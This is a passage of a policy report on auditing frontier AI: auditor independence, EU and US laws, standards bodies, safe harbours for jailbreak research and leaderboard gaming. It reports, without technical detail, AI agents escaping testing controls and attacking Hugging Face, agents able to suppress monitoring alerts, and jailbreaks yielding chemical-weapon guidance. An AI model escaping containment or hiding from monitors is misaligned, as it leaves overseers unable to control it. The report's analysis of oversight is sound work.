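A pool also wouldn't solve METR's problem, which is about access. An assigned auditor needs a right of access that the developer can't withdraw after a bad report. If auditors don't have that right, developers could still admit several evaluators at once, as more than 200 researchers and evaluators urged in a September 2026 letter. A group that softened its findings would then risk embarrassment if another group published the same problem in full.

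Cooling-off periods address the conflict of interest that arises when auditors hope to work for a developer they audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to wait before joining a developer and former employees to wait before auditing one. With so few experts, long waits could leave auditors unable to staff their projects, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who has recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task on an audit without leading it. This seems a sensible compromise if the audit report discloses it, though a narrow task can still decide the result.

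They also propose an accreditation programme, with a basic qualification and extra ones in fields such as biosecurity. It would help customers and governments recognise competent auditors and give auditors a licence they could lose. But Gujarat already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of striking off, and its auditors still wrote false reports, so accreditation is useful mainly if someone checks the auditors' work afterwards.

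Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit to oversee auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, with standards approved by government and the power to fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, which is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members, to prevent developers and auditors from controlling it. The overseer would still need experts who could recognise when an auditor's judgement was convenient rather than reasonable, and it would have to recruit them from the same small pool.

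Pooled payment and repeat audits look like the best of these proposals because they are the closest to what worked in Gujarat. Both depend on auditors having access that developers can't revoke.

### Can an audit become a ritual?

Audits spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. In his 1997 book *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued that audits often reassured people despite little evidence that they worked. Auditors found it hard to measure the quality of work such as teaching, so they checked whether an organisation had a system for monitoring quality. Organisations learned to produce the records auditors wanted. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people tended to demand more auditing instead of asking whether auditing could prevent scandals.

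The same could happen in AI. Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review, but it covers only procedures, so the company could pass even if its capability thresholds made no sense. Bauer-Kahan worries that developers may test their models for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations facing a legal requirement are more likely to do the minimum.

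Gujarat is also evidence that audits that have become rituals in Power's sense can be reformed. Its audits had produced cheap reports that hardly anyone believed, but after the researchers changed the incentives, the factories became cleaner. Outside evaluators of AI have also found things that a ritual audit would have missed, such as the combined attack on ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had thought impossible. To try to preserve this ability, Brundage and colleagues would give auditors general goals and let them change their methods or the scope of the audit when they find something unexpected.

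This reply works best for claims that somebody else can test. The researchers in Gujarat measured the pollution themselves, so they could show that the old audits were worthless. If an auditor approves a developer's argument that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, and nothing goes wrong for a year, the argument may have been sound or the company may have been lucky. Even an independent auditor could approve bad arguments of this kind for a long time before anyone noticed.

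## What evidence do laws require, and who fills in the details?

An auditor that depends on a developer's goodwill for access can lose it after one bad report. A law could give auditors a right of access that developers can't withdraw, but by December 2026 hardly any law did. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly required developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to do what they published.

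The main laws are the European Union's AI Act, three California laws (SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

| Regime | What the developer must show | Who chooses the method | Who judges whether it is enough | Outside check or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Evaluations of systemic risks, and measures to reduce them | The developer, within the Code's requirements | The developer, but the European Commission can overrule it | External evaluators, with exceptions. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
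| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The developer | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation, if the Attorney General sues |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new. The laws set up a scheme for recognising verifiers and a register of auditors | Verifiers and auditors, under state standards still to come | Verifiers and auditors, where a developer uses them | No penalty for a developer that hires no verifier |
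| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The developer | The developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A safety framework, including how the developer uses third parties | The developer | The developer. An auditor judges compliance | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
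| White House accord | Internal controls and outside assessment of them | The company | The company and its assessors | None in law |

The laws also differ in which models and harms they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, and most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that the American laws use "catastrophic" only for events on the scale of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

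### Europe's code and its exceptions

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Hardly any standardised protocols for catastrophic risk existed when the Act became law in 2024. To fill the gap, the Commission had thirteen independent experts draft a Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the Commission by other means that it complies.

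The Code settles some questions that the American laws leave to developers. Every signatory has to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release. But signatories still define their own risk levels and make their own case for why the remaining risk is acceptable.

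The Code also requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). This is stronger than anything in force in the United States, but it has two exceptions.

A developer doesn't need external evaluators for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. This avoids repeating work for every small update. However, the developer makes the comparison itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5.

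A developer is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a proper search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, so a developer could often use this exemption in good faith.

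Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to check what developers tell it by evaluating a model itself, either when the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation with a formal warning. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

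The UK and American institutes that test models have never had powers like these. The Commission also has a large fine to back them up. If Calder, the invented developer, had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine would be

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The Commission would still need staff who could run a better test than Calder's, or at least recognise a bad one. It would also have to show that Calder had breached a duty, which is harder when Calder defined the acceptable level of risk.

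### What three states ask for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office says the law mostly requires public reporting of models' capabilities, intended uses and risks, and of safety incidents. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds, test their models, judge their safeguards and use third parties.

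The Attorney General can seek penalties for violations, according to a summary from the Governor of California (2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so the embarrassment of losing the case would probably matter more than the money.

In July 2025, California legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire a third-party evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act included a similar requirement, which met fierce opposition and was not in the text the governor signed. Both states now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

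The rules on changing a framework are also limited. In California, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and signatories of the EU Code must send each update to the AI Office. Zhu points out that neither rule requires developers to list their changes. Anthropic keeps such a list for its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, a separate document whose wording on revisions is nearly identical to the Californian law's. The list describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the list against them.

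Illinois went further than the other two states. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside body every year to check whether they are obeying the law's rules on safety frameworks. This gives an outsider a regular legal role inside American frontier developers for the first time. But the yearly review, like an internal compliance audit, needn't consider whether the tests in a developer's framework are any good.

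California's two newer laws deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, provides for the state to recognise "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

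Neither law currently requires a frontier developer to hire a verifier, and the verification system isn't in place yet. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and to finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027.

### Why legislators left the details to developers

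The laws are alike partly because they resemble what the companies were already doing. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. The developers' own framework policies had the same parts. In 2025, Anthropic also published a model scheme intended for legislators. The bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while those that would have gone well beyond it failed.

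That could reflect lobbying, legislators' good sense or both. The most careful defence of the approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It argues that if governments write detailed rules now, they may lock in tests that are useless within a year, but if they wait until they understand the technology, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is a way to act while learning. Developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Officials check the claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

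The history of AI testing supports the worry that laws could lock in flawed tests. If a legislature had written SWE-bench Verified into law in 2024, developers would have had to keep reporting scores from a benchmark that OpenAI later found to be full of faults. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

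Public expertise is scarce too, and much of it goes to AI companies. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, who also worked on it, went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. They did the work before they moved, so their moves are no reason to dismiss its argument. But a state that wants to set its own technical standards has to recruit from the same pool as the companies it regulates.

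Another advantage of publication is that a company that ignores its own safety framework may now be breaking the law under SB 53, whereas before it risked only criticism.

### A weak promise is easy to keep

A law that enforces whatever a developer has promised puts the most careful developers at the greatest legal risk. Suppose Calder's framework guarantees outside testers 20 working days with every new model, while a competitor promises only to involve outsiders "as appropriate". If Calder gives its testers 18 days, it has broken its framework. The competitor could give outsiders no time and still comply if it decided that none was appropriate. Calder's lawyers would therefore probably advise it to adopt the competitor's vaguer wording.

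Charnock and colleagues quote vague commitments to external evaluation from the three largest developers. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluation by external parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase. OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". The laws didn't necessarily cause this vagueness, since OpenAI adopted its wording months before SB 53 passed. But the laws give companies no reason to be more precise, and the risk of a fine for breaking a precise promise gives them a reason to be vaguer.

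Companies are also difficult to compare when each is held to a different document. Two developers can both comply with SB 53 even if one would stop at a level of danger that the other accepts. Customers therefore learn very little about which model is safer from knowing that both developers complied.

Defenders of the approach can answer that legislators will tighten the rules as evidence comes in, but that works only if the laws bring in the evidence. They made a poor start in the summer of 2026, when the public first learned from Hugging Face, not from a filing under SB 53, that AI agents had attacked the company. In September, Newsom convened a group of experts and asked them to consider changing the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack (TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*). That suggests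 the existing definition, which is mostly based on death, injury or catastrophic risk, didn't clearly cover the year's best-known AI incident.

*Trust but Verify* presents the approach as a first stage, which is much easier to defend than a permanent settlement. It expects California to need better evaluation, fuller incident reports and some response to AI that automates its own development. But there is no guarantee that a legislature will take up the next stage before the companies and their lawyers have become comfortable with the first.

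### Who writes the technical standards?

In most industries, technical standards fill the gap between a general law and a particular test. A law might require lifts to be safe, and a standard then specifies how strong their cables must be. The AI laws are written as if standards will do the same for AI. SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they take account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and California's technology department must consider international standards when it recommends yearly changes to the law. Few such standards exist for catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the bodies that might write them work in very different ways.

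**NIST**, the American standards agency, writes its own guidance. Its staff publish a draft, anyone can comment, and the staff decide what to change. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary and covers AI of every kind. It sets out how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks, but explicitly doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. In 2024 NIST published more directly relevant draft guidance, on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, and in early 2026 it issued a draft on automated benchmark tests. These documents describe good practice, but a developer could follow them carefully and still choose its own threshold for how much help a model may give with, say, a biological weapon.

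The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute. These bodies nominate experts to a joint committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The experts negotiate a text over several drafts, and each national body gets one vote. Most experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which suits large companies better than campaign groups or small universities.

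The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can hire a certification firm to confirm that it meets the standard, as Anthropic has done. The certificate shows that the company has a system for assessing risks and reviewing its decisions. It doesn't show that any model is safe, because the company sets its own risk criteria under the standard. This certification is a good example of what worries the accounting professor Michael Power about audits that check systems instead of results.

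ISO standards take about three years from proposal to publication. In 2025, major models came out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, developers would release about ten in three years.

**CEN and CENELEC**, the European standards bodies, have the most legal influence. If they write a standard at the Commission's request and the Commission accepts it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act. But the Commission's 2023 request covered "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, not the catastrophic risks of general-purpose models. In July 2026, the EU postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because these standards were late. Nobody has written standards for frontier models yet, so the Code of Practice is used in their place.

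National delegations of experts sit on the European committee too. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee's membership in early 2025 and found that over half the members came from companies or consultancies. The group isn't neutral, but its finding isn't surprising, because people who build AI systems know most about them and their employers have the strongest interest in the wording.

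The Frontier Model Forum is quicker because it is smaller and its members largely agree. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and work with third parties. These reports are probably the closest thing to "industry-consensus best practices" for frontier risk, since they cover the relevant dangers and were written by people who have tested real models. They also make the process circular, because developers agree on a practice through their association, the law requires each developer to take account of industry practice, and each developer then reports that it has done so.

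None of the four has produced a standard for how many people, runs or days a test for a catastrophic ability needs, or for what result should stop a release. Technical committees may be the wrong place to decide when to stop a release, because their members don't answer to the voters who would bear the risk.

### California's plan to set the standard itself

Newsom's expert group gave its answer on 18 November 2026. Its four members were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. California's Government Operations Agency wrote a report with their advice. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that "the state, not companies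 themselves" should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and use.

This would reverse the logic of SB 53, which the same governor had signed only fourteen months earlier. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives more of the details:

- The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or skill.
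- Officials might assign auditors to companies, so that companies no longer chose their own.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, where they now have 15 days.
- Developers would have to show that they could shut a model down in an emergency, and the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to act.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they spend on it.

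Several of these ideas answer objections to the current laws. Having the state assign auditors resembles the reform that worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. An auditor assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about being invited back. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for the plan, says evaluators would have full access to the people and information they need, and the state would see their unredacted findings (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). If the legislature agrees, officials could read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report.

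The plan also shifts the burden of proof. Under SB 53, the Attorney General has to prove a violation. Wiblin explains that under the plan, a company would have to prove that it complied, and a court could forbid further development of a model until it did.

The content of the baseline standards is less clear. The report refers to national and international standards, which hardly cover frontier risk. Wiblin says the report also approvingly cites the work of Guidelight AI Standards, which drafts standards for frontier developers. Somebody will have to turn such drafts into numbers and procedures, and the state will compete with Anthropic and OpenAI to hire the people who can do it.

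None of the plan is law. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that Becerra also welcomed standards and independent verification but didn't mention the limit on AI that designs AI. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could speed this up with a two-thirds vote. The governor could also call a special session, and a law passed there would take effect about three months after the session ends.

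Companies might also challenge the law in court. They could argue that compulsory disclosure violates free speech, that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, or that an immediate shutdown order denies them due process. Anthropic has been friendly so far. Cuéllar, now its chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, though he didn't endorse the shutdown power in the statement CalMatters quotes.

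A shutdown requirement was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and CSIS concluded in mid-2026 that the idea had lost its support. A few months later, after a well-publicised attack, the governor's press release included it.

### A lawsuit based on older law

Courts can also set a standard after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta also enforces SB 53, but the two claims he announced rest on older and broader law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and fraudulent business practices.

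The nuisance claim is more interesting for the standard of evidence. Under SB 53, a court would ask whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, but in a nuisance case it can ask whether the risk OpenAI imposed on others was reasonable, whatever the framework contained. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). If a judge agreed, other developers would learn something about the minimum containment the law expects, which no statute specifies.

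The fraud claim is closer to SB 53 because it holds OpenAI to its own statements. Bonta's office says that OpenAI assured the public its experiments ran under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

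OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The case also shows how much a state depends on the developer for its evidence. Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, and says OpenAI has admitted to them but hasn't answered detailed questions. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to a passage first reported by CyberScoop and repeated in the Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Bonta also relies on what OpenAI chose to publish, including its October disclosure that internal agents could suppress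 monitoring alerts.

A company that had disclosed less might have been harder to sue, at least at first. This could discourage disclosure in a state whose main AI safety law relies on it. Once a case is under way, though, a court can order a company to hand over internal records, which METR and Apollo cannot do. But lawsuits are slow, and a judge who rules in 2028 on a test environment from 2026 will be ruling on technology that the company replaced long before.

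### Washington's voluntary approach

Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law. A bill called the Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, supports it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote on the bill, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

The Trump administration has put more effort into stopping state laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" rules. Overriding the states completely would take an act of Congress. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. Wiblin thinks another attempt is unlikely to succeed soon, though he advocates for California's plan and may be optimistic.

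Federal officials briefly considered a stricter approach. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of a process in which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the June order instead set up a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government early access to their models. CAISI, the federal testing centre, also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar people who weren't US citizens from Mythos and Fable. This showed that it could restrict a model quickly, but it acted under trade powers and without a general rule about what evidence would justify a restriction.

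The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements with outside assessors, according to ITPro. But no law stopped OpenAI from negotiating the scope of those assessments itself.

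## What can researchers establish without a developer's permission?

Some researchers study AI systems without a developer's invitation or a legal right of access. They pay for an ordinary account, download a model, read what companies publish or collect reports from users, though the developer still decides how much they can see.

### Products, weights, documents and users

Public products are the best place to look for weak safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up. An expert can confirm such a finding without inside knowledge by reading the model's answer and judging whether it is dangerous. An outsider learns much less from a failed attack. Longpre, Kapoor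 and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that a refusal may come from the model, a separate filter or the interface, and the user often can't tell which.

Researchers can do more with open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can retrain them, study their internal workings and keep unchanged copies. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the full recipe for the training data. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If an open model can do something dangerous, the leading closed models probably can too, but they may not share a fault that came from the open model's training.

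Published documents show what a company has promised, though they may not reveal whether it keeps those promises. Zhu found unannounced changes in safety frameworks using only published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication of evaluations, because OpenAI doesn't explicitly commit to having any of them replicated. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has outside experts grade companies' safety practices. No company scored above C+ in the summer of 2026, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

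Users' reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the total in the AI Incident Database rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. People also used AI more and may have reported more of what went wrong, so the increase doesn't mean AI became 55% more dangerous. To calculate a rate of harm, researchers would need the number of conversations, which the companies have.

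### Bans, lawsuits and models that disappear

In early 2024 Longpre and his co-authors compared the policies of seven developers. The terms of service of popular systems forbade jailbreaking and other tests that safety research requires. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or even sue. Longpre's team knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing images. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars on paid accounts that were not refunded.

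It is hard to know how much research these rules prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied partly on informal discussions with people who did this kind of research, and they acknowledge that these discussions leave out anyone too worried to begin.

American law adds to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who exceed their authorised access to a computer, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI research from Section 1201 because, it said, jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and evading limits on the number of requests don't violate the section. That reasoning helps researchers, but The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that other techniques may still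 be illegal. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute good-faith security research, but a study of whether a chatbot discriminates may not count as security research.

Researchers also need money and a model that stays the same. One run of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles on GPT-6 Astra cost at least $19,000, which few university groups could afford often. If a developer alters or retires a model during a study, nobody can repeat the work. Government restrictions can cause the same problem, as US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 did within days of its launch.

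### What a safe harbour would protect

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow stated rules. Under the legal one, a company wouldn't sue good-faith researchers, would treat their work as authorised and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would reverse a mistaken suspension after a transparent appeal. Researchers would have to avoid harming users or taking their data, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

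One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues have a good answer for the legal promise, which is that protection depends on what a person did, so someone who sold a jailbreak would lose it. The technical promise is harder to keep. If an account asks Tern, the invented model, how to grow a virus, Calder has to decide immediately whether to block the account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits vet researchers and take responsibility for their access. Researchers would then need permission again, but from one of these institutions rather than the company they were investigating.

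OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the idea. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still did not identify any major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* for other companies to adopt. The statement covers unintended behaviour as well as security flaws. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* does not name any frontier developer that has adopted it.

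Protection therefore varies by company and type of flaw. The entries for developers below describe the position in August 2026, mostly as Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it:

| Developer or law | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A safe harbour for some safety research, and rewards for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons | Applicants for rewards need approval and must keep all findings confidential |
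| Anthropic | Similar rewards, and an open channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Only the open channel lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Programmes for ordinary security flaws, where they have one | They exclude jailbreaks |
| EU Code of Practice | A ban on retaliation against external evaluators who follow set rules | It protects evaluators to whom the developer has given access |
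| California's SB 53 | Protection for whistleblowers inside companies | It has no equivalent for outside researchers |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's open channel to the government's action against Fable 5, which gave the company a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well. Other developers don't have to wait for similar pressure or a new law. Brundage and colleagues note that a company can use its own website to publish permission to test its models and a promise not to retaliate.

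### One flaw, several companies

Finding a jailbreak is sometimes easier than reporting it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Publishing the method would have put pressure on xAI, but it would also have let criminals use it.

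The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but a researcher who reports it under one company's confidentiality agreement may not be free to warn the others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software since 1988, passing reports to the relevant firms and arranging when to publish them.

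*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Elaine Zhu, Avijit Ghosh and Shayne Longpre, 2026) announced a tool based on this idea in July 2026. The tool's creators had examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that reporters often didn't know where to send a flaw and recipients rarely passed it on (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Anyone can use the tool to file a single report. CERT staff review the reports they receive and can arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. At launch, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and it can't make developers fix flaws.

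### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how much outsiders can learn from public information. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 about the resources used to build a model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use. One indicator is whether a company has published the code and prompts others would need to repeat its risk evaluations. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

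IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed many evaluations, but generally in too little detail for anyone to reproduce them, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year and Meta's by 29, though an unknown part of these drops came from the new criteria.

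The index measures disclosure, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean its models are safer than Anthropic's. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which suggests the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into the exercise. IBM's result still makes it hard for other developers to argue that secrecy is unavoidable, although IBM may have fewer secrets that its rivals want. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results as the latest.

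### Private trials in a public ranking

Companies can also choose which results the public sees. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their scores, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

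A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that some developers, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own models in the Arena and found that even identical copies could receive different scores. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

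The Arena's operators replied that any developer could test variants, and that they published scores only for models that a developer released. They also called the simulation flawed, because a developer that picks the best of several models may simply have a better model. A rough calculation gives this reply some support. Suppose each variant gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Chance then moves its win rate by about 0.9 percentage points, which is worth about 6 points on the Arena's scale. The best of ten equally good variants would come out about 1.5 times that far above its true score:

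1.5 × 6 ≈ 9 points

A gain of 100 points would therefore require variants that voters liked to different degrees. But the public still couldn't see how many variants a developer had tested to get a score, and a developer that tests 27 is more likely to match voters' tastes than one that tests a single variant. The variant a company advertises may also differ from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta promoted the high ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but the version people could download ranked far lower.

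### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Even a research group that builds its own test may depend on the companies whose models it tests. In 2024 Epoch AI published results from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept private so that models couldn't memorise the answers. That December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until after this announcement.

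OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and that a contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them, and planned to keep some solutions from OpenAI as a check.

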